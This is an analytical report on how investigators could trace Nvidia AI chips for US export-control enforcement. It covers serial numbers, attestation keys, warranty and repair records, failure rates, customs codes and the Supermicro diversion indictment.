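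Taiwan's large contract builders are the easiest foreign companies for US investigators to reach. Several have American plants, and they all depend on American chips and customers. A court may be able to order an American subsidiary to hand over its parent's documents, if the subsidiary has enough control over those documents. A small Taiwanese reseller has no such ties, so investigators would probably need help from Taiwan's authorities.

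Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits to export high-performance US AI chips or move them through the country, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). In November 2026, its trade ministry was checking whether chips imported by a company called Speedmatrix had later left the country lawfully. Permit records should help trace declared exports, but they don't show which Malaysian company has a server that stayed in the country, and they omit smuggled chips because smugglers won't apply for permits.

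Machines can generally be traced only as far as China. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in the country to foreign law-enforcement agencies without official approval. A reseller in Shenzhen also does not break Chinese law merely by selling a restricted Nvidia chip, so the local authorities have no obvious reason to investigate the sale.

The United States can still put pressure on companies and governments outside its jurisdiction. BIS can cut a company off from American technology, and under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. This pressure may persuade a distributor to share its records, but it can't recover serial numbers that the distributor never wrote down.

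### Industry's objections

Companies object to sharing customer lists, which would be valuable to a competitor. The law already protects much of what they give BIS in license applications and surveys. An investigator could also send a maker the serial numbers from suspicious listings and ask only for the first buyer of each, so that the maker would not have to reveal the rest of its sales.

The objection that tracing costs too much is stronger for resellers than for makers. Storing the records would cost little, since a file with a 200-byte entry for each of the 7 million Hoppers and Blackwells in Jensen Huang's totals would take up about 1.4 gigabytes. Checking that buyers are who they claim to be is expensive. A seller might track its direct customers and perhaps the next buyers, but Tom's Hardware's *Sanctioned China firms creating front companies to acquire AI chips, says report* argues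 that tracing products all the way to their users would be prohibitively expensive and might drive away legitimate clients. It also notes that a sanctioned firm can easily set up a new company, and gives Sugon and its offshoot Nettrix as an example.

C4ADS replies that the rules already require exporters to trace end users down the supply chain, but that enforcement is missing. It wants stronger, consistently applied verification duties for the companies in between. CNAS similarly recommends that chip companies require their distributors to make the same checks the chip companies do. Contracts that require this should work reasonably well on distributors that want to keep buying from Nvidia or Dell, but they are unlikely to restrain a shell company that expects to make one large purchase and disappear.

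CNAS proposed requiring sellers to notify BIS of every transfer, which better addresses the cost objection. Each seller would report only its own buyer, and BIS would join the reports into a chain, so Dell would not have to follow a server through three resellers. A missing notice would also show BIS where to start investigating.

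## Using serial numbers and built-in chip identities

Sales files and build records list machines by serial number, so they are useful only if the number on a machine belongs to it. An AI server carries several identifiers, and some are much easier to copy or move than others.

### Labels, software serials and identity keys

*How to Locate the Serial Number of an NVIDIA GPU* (Nvidia, 2023) shows the serial number and a barcode on the back plate of the card. The server maker puts its own label on the chassis and usually on the shipping box. Reading these printed labels takes no equipment, and a photo is enough, but someone could peel a label off and stick it on something else.

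Nvidia's management tool, nvidia-smi, also reports the GPU's serial number. The tool's manual, hosted by Arch Linux, describes this number as globally unique and immutable and says that it matches the printed one. The number stays with the GPU if someone moves it to another server. But the tool's output is unsigned plain text, so the reader has to trust the computer that produced it.

Administrators can often get GPU serials without using the server's operating system. Many servers have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer for remote maintenance. Nvidia's guide shows where the Dell, HPE and Lenovo versions list GPU serials. Some controllers can't list them, but others can send the list to a script, so a cooperative data center could inventory thousands of GPUs quickly.

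The device identity key is a secret number inside the chip. According to Edgeless Systems, which makes security software for such chips, every H100 has its own private key, fixed in fuses during production, and Nvidia's certificate authority certifies the matching public key. To check a chip's identity, a verifier sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key, and the verifier checks the signature against Nvidia's certificate. Nvidia's documentation calls this check attestation. Nvidia runs an online service for it, but a verifier can also do it offline. Another chip can't pass the check with a copied certificate because it lacks the private key.

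| | Printed label | Serial in software | Device identity key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | Nvidia for the GPU, the server maker for the chassis | Nvidia | The factory sets the key and Nvidia certifies it |
| Who can read it | Anyone who can see it | Anyone with a login to the server or its controller | Nobody can read the key, but anyone who can send the chip a challenge can check it |
| Can it move to another object? | Easily | It stays with the GPU, but a manipulated computer could display a different number | Only if someone extracts the key from the chip |
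| Does reading it need the owner? | Not if the unit is on sale or in custody | Yes, while the owner controls the server | Yes, while the owner controls the server |

According to Nvidia's technical blog, the security hardware behind attestation first appeared in Hopper, so older chips such as the A100 and A800 have only the label and the software serial. The roughly 7 million Hoppers and Blackwells in Jensen Huang's 2025 totals should all have the security hardware.

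The certificates may provide another list of chips. Nvidia describes a chain of certificates for the switch trays that connect its GPUs, running from a central authority to separate issuers for each factory. If it certifies GPUs in a similar way and keeps copies of the certificates, it has a list of every GPU since Hopper, probably sorted by factory. Like TSMC's list of dies, this list wouldn't include the buyers.

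### Tracing a unit that turns up

An investigator who has a GPU's serial number may be able to trace the first buyer through the server maker's build record. The reliability of the serial number depends on where the GPU was found.

A seizure gives the best evidence because officials have the hardware. They can switch the server on and compare the serial number on the label with the one the software reports. If the two differ, someone has probably tampered with one of them. Officials can then send the chip a cryptographic challenge to verify its built-in identity. If it passes, and Nvidia recorded the chip's certificate together with its serial number, Nvidia could tell them which number the GPU had when it left the factory.

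A resale listing usually gives an investigator only a photo. The label in the photo may belong to another unit, or the seller may have copied the photo from someone else's listing. A screenshot from nvidia-smi is slightly better evidence, but it is easy to edit. The investigator would have to buy the GPU or get access to it to be sure.

Repair shops have the hardware and a reason to read its serial number. Dell's *PowerEdge* support page explains how to find the faulty GPU in a server that may hold ten of them. The technician matches the customer's nvidia-smi output to Dell's own hardware report, and Dell recommends using the serial number because it is the easiest identifier to search for. Support files therefore probably contain the serial numbers of many failed GPUs, alongside any warranty claims. A completely dead GPU can't respond to a challenge that checks its built-in identity, so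 for some units the label is the only evidence.

A GPU's serial number may reveal when and where it was made. Nvidia's guide doesn't explain the digits, but the *Jetson Xavier NX Series Product Marking Specification* (Nvidia, 2022) explains those used on Jetson modules, which are small computers for devices such as robots. The first three digits identify the contract manufacturer, the next four give the week and year, and the last six are a counter that goes up by one with each unit built that week.

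The sample serials in the guide also have 13 digits, and most of them make sense in this layout. The H100's serial would mean week 26 of 2022, eight weeks before the date on the screen output that shows it. One sample doesn't fit, because it would mean April 2019 and the guide gives the unit's production date as April 2021. That serial may be a placeholder, since the guide uses it for both a GPU and a baseboard.

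If data-center GPUs use this layout, the build date would help investigators interpret a Chinese resale listing. An A100 built in 2021 may have entered China lawfully, because US controls on it began in 2022. One built in mid-2023 more likely got there through diversion.

### Estimating a total from a sample

Serial numbers can also help estimate how many units exist. In the Second World War, Allied analysts used serial numbers from captured German tanks and their parts to estimate production. For August 1942 they estimated 327 tanks, while conventional intelligence had suggested 1,550. German records later showed 342.

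The method assumes that a factory numbers its units 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that the sample is random. If *k* is the number of serials in the sample and *m* is the highest of them, the estimate is

**total = m + m/k − 1**

Suppose an investigator has 10 serials, the highest of which is 4,000. The 3,990 unseen numbers below 4,000 fall into 10 gaps, one before each serial in the sample, averaging 399 numbers each. The gap between 4,000 and the true end of the sequence should be about as long on average, so the estimate is 4,000 + 399 = 4,399.

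| Serials in the sample | Highest serial | Estimated total | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 5,999 | 4,100–17,900 |
| 10 | 4,000 | 4,399 | 4,020–5,400 |
| 40 | 4,000 | 4,099 | 4,005–4,310 |

The upper limit of the middle interval is 5,400 because, if that many units existed, there would be only a 5% chance that all 10 serials were 4,000 or lower. A useful estimate needs more than two serials, and ten are enough.

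GPU serials don't fit the assumption of a single sequence if they use the Jetson layout, because the counter starts again every week at each factory. Nvidia's guide happens to allow a small demonstration. Two of its sample serials would come from the same factory in the second week of 2020, with counters of 11,008 and 12,233. The formula gives

12,233 + 12,233 ÷ 2 − 1 ≈ 18,300 units,

with an interval from about 12,600 to 55,000. Even this wide interval is too optimistic, since both GPUs were in the same computer and so weren't independent draws. The counter may also cover every kind of board that the factory built for Nvidia that week, including gaming cards. And if several GPUs share one board, they can share a serial number, according to Nvidia's manual, so the method would count boards.

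An investigator can still estimate annual production well when serial counters reset weekly. Suppose three factories build similar numbers of H100s every week, each with its own weekly counter, for 156 counters a year. Two random serials from each counter, 312 in all, would give poor weekly estimates, but the errors would largely cancel in the sum, and the 90% interval for the year's total would be about 5% either way. If the 312 serials were instead drawn at random from the whole year, some counters would have none, and the investigator would have to estimate their output from neighboring weeks.

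Getting a random sample is much harder. The serials investigators see come from seizures, listings and repairs, and hyperscalers' machines seldom appear in the first two. Suppose a factory builds 30,000 GPUs in a week and the last 10,000 go to Microsoft, which never resells any. The highest serial on the resale market can't exceed 20,000, and collecting more listings would make the investigator more confident in an estimate that is too low. Within each week, high and low numbers must be equally likely to turn up, though the sample can include more serials from some weeks than others.

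This method would add little to what is known about Nvidia's total, because revenue and Huang's statements already give a fairly good count. It could be more useful for Huawei's Ascends, since published estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 to 805,000. An investigator would first need to know how Huawei numbers the chips.

### The Supermicro indictment

A criminal case in New York shows that a label may prove little. In March 2026, prosecutors unsealed an indictment against three people linked to Supermicro: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member at the time; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarizes the charges.

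Prosecutors allege that the three arranged for a Southeast Asian company to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. They say many of the servers went on to China without a license, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. The indictment mentions H100, H200 and B200 GPUs, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. At SemiAnalysis's 2023 estimate of $34,000 per GPU for a complete H100 server, $510 million would buy 15,000 GPUs and $2.5 billion would buy about 74,000. The actual numbers were probably lower because B200 servers cost more.

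The allegation most relevant to an inventory is that inspectors were deceived. Prosecutors allege that non-working replicas stood in for servers that had already left for China, first during a Supermicro audit in August 2025 and later for a Commerce Department inspection in December. They also allege that the replicas for the December inspection carried serial-number stickers. If the stickers came from the real servers, every number would have matched the sales file, but the match would have proved only that the stickers were in the warehouse.

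These are allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent. When prosecutors announced the charges, Liaw and Sun had been arrested and Chang was a fugitive. Supermicro is not a defendant. Its chief executive said the company had been deceived and had cut ties with all three, and its independent directors opened an investigation.

Inspectors could have exposed a non-working replica without cryptography by trying to switch it on. A working server is harder to check, since it could contain cheaper GPUs or GPUs from another sale. Challenging the GPUs' identity keys would establish whether they are genuine Nvidia chips. To check whether they are the chips listed in the sales file, an inspector would also need Nvidia's or the server maker's record matching keys to serial numbers.

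A valid signature doesn't prove that the chip is in the room, since a network can carry the challenge to a chip somewhere else. The inspector would have to connect to the server directly and cut its other connections. A warehouse may lack the power to run many AI servers at once, but it could probably run one at a time. If 10% of the machines were replicas, testing 29 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If half were replicas, testing five would be enough. Checking keys this way would also strengthen Shavit's proposed inspections, which rely on serial numbers.

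### What Nvidia can track

An identity key can't reveal a chip's location by itself. Intel runs a verification service that forwards evidence from Nvidia GPUs to Nvidia's own service, and it says this evidence comes from the Nvidia driver on the server that holds the GPU. For a chip already sold, someone therefore has to run software on that server, so either the owner must cooperate or an investigator must get physical access or a login.

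TechSpot reported that Nvidia used to say it could not track its products after a sale. But in December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for monitoring GPUs across data centers. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* cites a Reuters report that the location feature is optional, customer-installed software that can indicate which country a chip is in. That would not be precise enough to identify the building.

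In November 2026, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the Chip Security Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could implement the act's location requirements. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays the interview, quotes their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the act's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

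Foster's account comes from one side of a private conversation, but it is plausible. He had earlier told Reuters that much of the necessary technology was already built into Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed. The industry may be objecting to the mandate's cost or reliability rather than its feasibility. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) adds that the bill would accept facility inspections or company attestations instead of location signals, so implementing it might not require tracking every chip electronically. Nothing in the account suggests that Nvidia can already locate chips whose owners have not installed its software.

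Nvidia went further on November 30, announcing in *NVIDIA Announces Expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance Programs* that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, so that they can verify the identity and location of their GPUs for BIS audits. It will also keep checking customers' sites after shipment. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the announcement came a week after Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, who had resigned as chief executive earlier in November. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that Huang was due to face questions in Congress the day after the announcement about reports of advanced chips reaching China.

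Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about 1.4% of the 7 million Hoppers and Blackwells that Nvidia had sold outside China by October 2025, and a smaller share of the total now that Nvidia has sold more. The new requirement should raise the number, though it isn't clear whether it applies to GPUs that neoclouds already own. It also won't cover GPUs held by smugglers who no longer need Nvidia's support.

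The tool would be more useful if Nvidia compared the GPUs that report their location with server makers' sales records. If a neocloud in Johor had bought 320 GPUs and only 192 were reporting, BIS could ask to see the other 128. Some might be broken or still in storage, but the owner would have to produce them, and an inspector could then check their keys.

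## Following chips after delivery: warranty, repair, failure and retirement

Fleet Intelligence reports only on GPUs whose owners install it. The maker may not learn anything more about other chips until an owner asks for a repair, technical help or a software license. Records of these requests can confirm where some chips went. Failure records also help estimate how many of the shipped chips still work.

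### What warranty and support files contain

Support contracts give the best location data. Under Nvidia's *Enterprise Solution Support Terms and Conditions* (2025), customers must register the address where they installed the product, and Nvidia can refuse to help those who don't. Customers also report each January what they bought the previous year, and Nvidia may visit the site to check. Because the fee depends on the number of installed products, customers have some incentive to underreport. If an audit finds that a customer underpaid by more than 5%, the customer also pays for the audit.

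According to Nvidia's support guide, the file for each contract identifies the account, the product and, where applicable, the serial number. Customers must tell Nvidia when they move the equipment, and they have a practical reason to, since Nvidia needs the right address to ship a replacement by the next business day.

From a simple warranty claim, Nvidia may learn which GPU failed but not where it was. If a GPU in another company's server fails, Nvidia helps diagnose the fault, but the customer has to return the part through the server maker. Nvidia's *Product Warranties* page likewise directs most customers to their distributor or reseller first. Supermicro asks for the serial number, the invoice and the reason for the return, but not for the machine's location.

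Some makers also ask customers to report resales. *Hewlett Packard Enterprise Packaged Support Services Terms*, published in 2021 for the Americas, requires registration within ten days of buying support, and again after a move or resale. Dell has a similar transfer form, though its guide is written largely for PCs. Nvidia's *Services for DGX Products Terms and Conditions* (2023) requires buyers of the company's own complete servers to purchase support with the machine.

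| Coverage | Length | Can a new owner take it over? | Location data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia enterprise support | Set by the contract | No | Installation address, plus a yearly inventory |
| Nvidia DGX support | Set by the contract, from shipment | No | Registration; customers with four-hour service must report moves |
| Supermicro GPU systems | 3 years for labor, 1 year for parts | No | None on the return form |
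| Dell service contract | Set by the contract | Yes, with the whole machine | New owner's address and country |
| HPE packaged support | Set by the contract | Yes, if the seller informs HPE | Registration, updated after a move |

A server's warranty may not cover the GPUs inside it. Supermicro's warranty excludes parts from other suppliers, and GIGABYTE's *Enterprise Products Warranty Information* refers buyers to the original manufacturer's terms or the purchase order. *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, cites industry sources as saying that Nvidia GPUs normally have a three-year warranty outside China.

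Warranty terms also offer some evidence about the factory records. Under its *General Warranty*, the server maker MiTAC can work out a product's shipping date from its serial number when the invoice is missing, so it probably keeps shipping dates by serial number.

Nvidia's AI Enterprise software comes free for five years with the H100 PCIe, H100 NVL and H200 NVL plug-in cards. Owners activate the license by registering the GPU serial numbers with Nvidia. According to Nvidia's licensing guide, the license period starts 90 days after Nvidia ships the card to the server maker, and customers can't change the date. Nvidia must therefore have a shipping date for each of these cards, even if nobody activates the license. But the guide doesn't list the modules on eight-GPU boards, which large clusters mostly use.

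### Owners who leave few traces

Hyperscalers can keep spare GPUs and do many repairs themselves. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui and Ranjan, 2025) covers two and a half years of GPU errors on Delta, an AI system with A100s and H100s. In its simulation of larger systems, operators needed 5–20% extra capacity to make up for GPU failures. An operator with that many spares can swap a faulty GPU immediately and return broken ones in batches from a central warehouse, in which case the maker would know who owned them but not which building they had been used in.

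Nvidia's and Supermicro's coverage ends when a machine is resold, so second-hand buyers have little reason to contact them. Buyers of Dell and HPE machines have a reason to contact the manufacturer only if they want the remaining coverage. Dell transfers a service contract only with the entire system, so someone who buys a single GPU removed from a server gains nothing by registering it.

Holders of diverted chips have the strongest reason to stay away. HPE's terms, for example, make a transfer invalid if it breaches export rules.

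### How many chips the maker sees again

Suppose a share *f* of chips fails each year and a share *w* of those failures reaches the maker. If every chip has the same risk each year, then after *t* years the maker has seen this share at least once:

**share seen = 1 − (1 − f × w)ᵗ**

Meta's training run for its Llama 3 model gives a value for *f*. Lockwood reproduces Meta's count of interruptions over 54 days on about 16,400 H100s. Faulty GPUs caused 148 and GPU memory caused 72, so the annual rate was

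220 ÷ 16,400 × 365 ÷ 54 = 9%.

Nobody has published a value for *w*. It might be 80% for a company that relies on its server maker for repairs and 20% for one with its own repair staff.

| Years since delivery | Seen if w = 80% | Seen if w = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 2% |
| 3 | 20% | 5% |
| 5 | 31% | 9% |

The five-year row is probably too high, because fewer owners would contact the maker after the warranty ends. Even if every failure were reported, the maker would have seen only 25% of the chips after three years. Most of the installed base is much less than three years old, because new computing capacity doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that pace, the maker would have seen about 7% of all the computing power ever sold if *w* is 80%, and 2% if *w* is 20%.

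Warranty files are useful for checking a register, though they can't replace it. If a server maker's sales file places a GPU in Johor but the owner requests a replacement from Jakarta, the discrepancy warrants investigation.

Warranty Week's *Discrete GPU Warranty Expenses* (2026) found that the warranty payments in Nvidia's accounts grew by 1000% from 2024 to 2025, from $81 million to $894 million, as TweakTown relayed. At Epoch AI's production cost of $6,400 for a B200, $894 million would pay for about 140,000 replacements, or about 2% of the 7 million Hoppers and Blackwells Nvidia had sold by October 2025. This comparison is very rough because the payments also include gaming cards. The increase also doesn't mean that failures rose elevenfold, since Nvidia sold more chips in 2025 and Blackwells probably cost more to replace.

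### Repair shops in China

Nvidia can't legally repair or replace restricted chips in China, so independent shops do it. Reuters reported in July 2025 that there were about a dozen, citing two of them in Shenzhen. Both mostly fix H100s and also handle A100s. One repairs up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month and has a test room that can hold 256 servers. The other can repair up to 200 a month.

Together the two firms can repair 8,400 chips a year. The industry sources said an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. If owners send in each chip once every two to five years, 8,400 repairs a year would come from 17,000 to 42,000 chips.

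TechRadar's *Potentially tens of thousands of faulty Nvidia AI chips* applies the larger firm's 500 repairs a month to about 12 firms, which gives 72,000 repairs a year out of 144,000 to 360,000 chips. This estimate seems too high, since the only other firm with a known capacity can repair 200 a month. If the remaining ten firms also have that capacity, the total is 32,400 repairs a year out of 65,000 to 162,000 chips.

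The repair trade is good evidence that there were at least tens of thousands of restricted chips in China in 2025, but it can't set an upper limit or show how many were smuggled. Some of the A100s entered China lawfully before the 2022 controls, and the shops may have been working below capacity. But many smuggled chips were probably too new to need repair, and large owners may have their own technicians.

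Repair also affects how many losses to subtract. An investigator who assumed that chips in China are scrapped at their first fault would subtract too many, because the larger repair firm charges only $1,400 to $2,800 per repair, a small fraction of an H100's price. That price weighs against an Nvidia spokesperson's statement to Reuters that using restricted products without approved support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically."

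### How many chips have failed for good

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that failures had removed about 7% of installed Nvidia computing power, or up to 27% under pessimistic assumptions. Most newer evidence suggests that the 27% figure is much too high.

Meta's rate of 9% a year probably overstates permanent losses, because it counts interruptions, and a GPU can often return to work after a reset or repair. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report of hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month. If that rate is per server rather than per GPU, it is fairly close to Meta's, because at 9% a year per GPU, about 6% of eight-GPU servers would have a GPU fault each month.

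Longer records come from Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Goedecke summarizes them in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*. In the best-cooled part of the machine, over 95% of the GPUs survived three years, so less than 1.7% were lost per year. After six years, survival there ranged from over 60% to over 90%, depending on the GPU's position. Titan's GPUs were older models that drew less power than an H100, so newer ones may not last as long.

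The shortest estimate of datacenter GPU service life, one to three years, comes from an unnamed Alphabet architect and was reported in Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*. Goedecke traces the estimate to what looks like a paid interview for investors, where experts have an incentive to sound certain. He also notes that Google has claimed to run eight-year-old TPUs at full utilization.

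Even a three-year lifespan would have removed surprisingly little of the total so far. Three years contain four doublings of nine months, so chips more than three years old account for only 1/16, or 6%, of all the computing power ever sold. If chips instead fail at a steady rate, the calculation is

**lost share = a ÷ (a + g),**

where *a* is the rate of loss and *g* the growth rate of sales, both compounded continuously. A nine-month doubling time gives *g* = 0.92. An annual loss of 9% gives *a* = 0.094, so the lost share is 0.094 ÷ 1.014, or 9%.

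| Assumption | Share of all computing power sold that is now lost |
|---|---|
| 1.7% of chips fail each year, as in Titan's best-cooled part | 2% |
| 9% fail each year, the rate of interruptions at Meta | 9% |
| Every chip fails after exactly three years | 6% |
| Every chip fails after exactly two years | 16% |
| Every chip fails after exactly one year | 40% |

Epoch AI's 7% is well within this range. Reaching 27% would require more than a quarter of all chips to fail every year. A loss of 2–9% seems more likely, which would be 0.4–1.8 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025.

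The loss is larger for older models. The 2.67 million H100s and H200s in Epoch AI's count for 2024 were about 2.4 years old on average in December 2026. At a failure rate of 1.7% a year, 4% of them would have failed by then, leaving 2.6 million. At 9% a year, 20% would have failed, leaving 2.1 million. Losses by model and year are therefore more useful than a single percentage for finding particular machines.

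When Nvidia replaces a dead GPU for free under warranty, the owner still has a working GPU, but Nvidia's revenue includes only the first one. Subtracting the dead GPU from sales would therefore make the total one too low. Nvidia's terms for its own servers also allow it to use refurbished parts, so a GPU that one customer returned may reappear at another customer's site.

### Retired and resold chips

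Owners can stop using a chip long before it fails. Goedecke gives the example of a B100 that draws twice as much power as an A100 and does five times as much work. A data center that can't get more electricity could do 2.5 times as much work by replacing its A100s with B100s. The operators of the Titan supercomputer retired it for this reason while it could still run.

Depreciation schedules, which spread a machine's cost over its expected useful life, are a poor guide to when chips are retired. Compute Law Blog's *Hardware lifecycle, warranty, and retirement for AI data centers* says many large operators use schedules of five to six years, but it puts the practical life of a GPU in cutting-edge training at two to three. Both figures could be right, because an owner can move an old GPU from training to less demanding work. Epoch AI assumes a typical lifespan of three to six years. In February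 2026, the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired an A100 server. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020, so the oldest were then nearly six years old.

A retired chip may still belong in the installed base. The correction depends on what the owner did with it:

| What happened | World total | Owner and country |
|---|---|---|
| Failed, then scrapped | Subtract it | Subtract it |
| Failed, then repaired | No change | No change |
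| Failed, then replaced free of charge | No change from the sales count | No change |
| Switched off but working | No change | No change |
| Resold | No change | Move it to the new owner, and country if different |
| Scrapped while working | Subtract it | Subtract it |

Resale causes the largest errors in an inventory broken down by owner. Suppose a cloud company bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, scrapped 1,000 and sold 4,000. The world total falls by only 1,000, but the company now has 5,000, half of what the sales records show. If the buyers never register the machines, the inventory will still list the 4,000 resold A100s under the wrong owner.

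### Sold but not yet running

Nvidia also holds chips that have never reached a customer. It had about $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, including materials, unfinished products and gaming chips. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $68.1 billion for the quarter to January 2026, with a gross margin of 75%, so the goods it sold that quarter cost about $17 billion. At cost, the inventory equals nearly four months of sales.

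Epoch AI notes that a count based on revenue already excludes this inventory, so an investigator should not subtract it. The count does include chips that Nvidia has delivered to a server maker, and finished servers that are in transit or waiting for power. These belong in the installed base, but none of them is running yet.

Nvidia's software license gives a rough idea of this delay. The 90 days before the license starts are meant to allow for building and delivering the server, but the real delay varies. In Epoch AI's model, CoreWeave's delay fell to about five weeks by the end of 2025. Some machines take much longer, and Nvidia gives DGX buyers up to six months to use the installation service they have paid for.

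Because sales grow so fast, a short delay affects a large share of the chips. If sales double every nine months and every chip starts running *L* months after its sale, the share not yet running is

**1 − 2^(−L/9)**

| Delay | Share of computing power sold but not yet running |
|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 8% |
| 3 months | 21% |
| 6 months | 37% |

With a three-month delay, about 4 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would not have been running yet. That is more than twice 1.8 million, the highest estimate above for losses from failure.

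## Reading customs and shipping records

Moving a server across a border normally means declaring it to customs on both sides, even if the owner never contacts its maker. These declarations become available in two forms. National trade statistics add up all the goods with the same HS code that moved between two countries in a month. They cover nearly all declared trade but don't identify the buyers or sellers. A shipment record covers one consignment and often names the sender and receiver, and sometimes the chip model, but only some countries release these records.

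### What an investigator can buy

According to AI Analytics, a row of US trade statistics contains a ten-digit product code, the partner country, the port, the month, the value and usually a quantity. It has no company names and no description beyond the code.

Data firms compile shipment records from two kinds of documents. A manifest is the carrier's list of the cargo on a ship or plane. A declaration is the trader's own filing with customs, which includes the HS code and the value. AI servers are expensive enough that owners usually send them by air. US law makes ship manifests public, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that customs doesn't have to release aircraft manifests, so American shipment data miss most AI servers. Data from countries that release declarations include air freight.

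| Country | Records with company names |
|---|---|
| India, Vietnam | On sale, including air freight |
| Malaysia | Some on sale, including air freight |
| Russia | On sale, although the government stopped publishing detailed statistics in 2022 |
| United States | Ship manifests only, and importers can ask to have their names withheld |
| China, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Singapore, Japan, European Union | Generally closed |

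Coverage changes as governments open or close access, and sellers of the data don't always explain where they got it.

When a country doesn't release its shipment records, an investigator can sometimes find its exports in the import records of a trading partner that does. The investigative group All Eyes on Wagner found A100s in Vietnamese and Indian import data that had come from Nvidia's Singapore branch by way of Taiwan, although neither Singapore nor Taiwan releases such records. This doesn't work for a server that goes from Taiwan to Singapore, then to Hong Kong and Shenzhen, because none of those places releases them.

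### The codes that cover AI hardware

The first four digits of an HS code are the heading, and the first six are the same around the world. Countries can add more digits of their own. No six-digit code is only for AI hardware:

| Code | Official scope | AI hardware | Other goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units | Complete AI servers | Ordinary servers, desktop computers without a screen |
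| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | Some add-in cards | Many other cards and attachments |
| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories of computers | GPU modules, boards and cards | Motherboards, memory modules, cases |
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Packaged chips not yet on a board | Processors for phones, cars and appliances |

A GPU's code therefore changes as it moves through the supply chain, from chip to part to computer. AEI, an American think tank, notes that once a factory has built any chip into a device, trade statistics count only the device. Adding up all four codes would count many GPUs two or three times.

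Analysts also disagree about which customs codes cover AI hardware. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) places Nvidia's complete servers under 8471.50 and its accelerators and cards under 8473.30. The trade-data site OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses 8471.80 for servers and 8542.31 for AI chips. In 2023, world imports were $35 billion under 8471.80 and $304 billion under 8542.31. The $304 billion is about eight times Nvidia's Compute revenue for roughly the same year, so most of it can't be AI accelerators. Taiwan alone exported $165 billion of goods under heading 8542 in 2024, according to the International Trade Administration's *Taiwan Country Commercial Guide*.

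The longer national codes help somewhat. Waugh, in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, used a large language model to pick out the ten-digit US codes for products that go into building or running AI infrastructure. These products made up 23% of US imports in 2025. Imports of them had grown 73% since 2023, compared with 3% for everything else. The category is much wider than accelerators, but the difference in growth suggests the model picked out the codes reasonably well.

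Quantities are useful too, because an AI server costs so much more than an ordinary one. Suppose a country imports 10,000 machines under 8471.50 in a month for $400 million, an average of $40,000. If ordinary machines cost $8,000 each and eight-GPU servers cost $280,000, the number of AI servers, *x*, follows from

8,000 × (10,000 − x) + 280,000 × x = 400,000,000,

which gives about 1,180 AI servers with 9,400 GPUs. They are 12% of the machines but 82% of the value. The answer isn't very sensitive to the price of ordinary machines. At $4,000 it would be about 1,300 AI servers, and at $15,000 about 940. The price of the AI servers matters more, and the method fails if the country reports weight instead of the number of machines.

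### Taiwan's exports to Malaysia in 2025

Taiwan is the obvious place to start counting because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged there. 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that Epoch AI's estimate of national shares relies on this fact. The estimate gives China 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of their computing power, so the average chip in China is about half as fast as the average elsewhere. The United States' share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

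An installed-base estimate has to track chips beyond their first stop. Waugh found that Mexico is a key partner for the United States in both directions of this trade. If a GPU board goes from Taiwan to a Mexican factory and then to Texas inside a server, counting every border crossing would count it twice, and counting only the first would place it in Mexico. Customs records also miss chips that never cross a border, so Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* adds data on domestic production. Taiwan itself can be hard to find in trade data. The widely used BACI dataset includes it under "Other Asia, nes" (not elsewhere specified), according to World Trade Atlas.

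Trade with Malaysia shows how badly a broad customs code can mislead. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems there in March 2025, 366% more than a year earlier. A month later, the site's article *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* put "GPU imports" at $6.45 billion for the first four months of the year, more than in all of 2024. At $25,000 to $50,000 per GPU, that amount would buy 129,000 to 258,000 GPUs.

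Both reports relied on totals for four-digit customs headings rather than counts of GPUs, and heading 8471 includes laptops and storage drives as well as AI servers. Taiwan also publishes figures for longer codes. Using 8471.50 alone would exclude the laptops and drives, but not ordinary servers. The two reports also don't seem to cover the same goods. Their totals for March 2025 are similar, at $1.87 billion and $1.96 billion, but for March 2023 the first gives $3.4 million, while the second's growth rate implies about $56 million.

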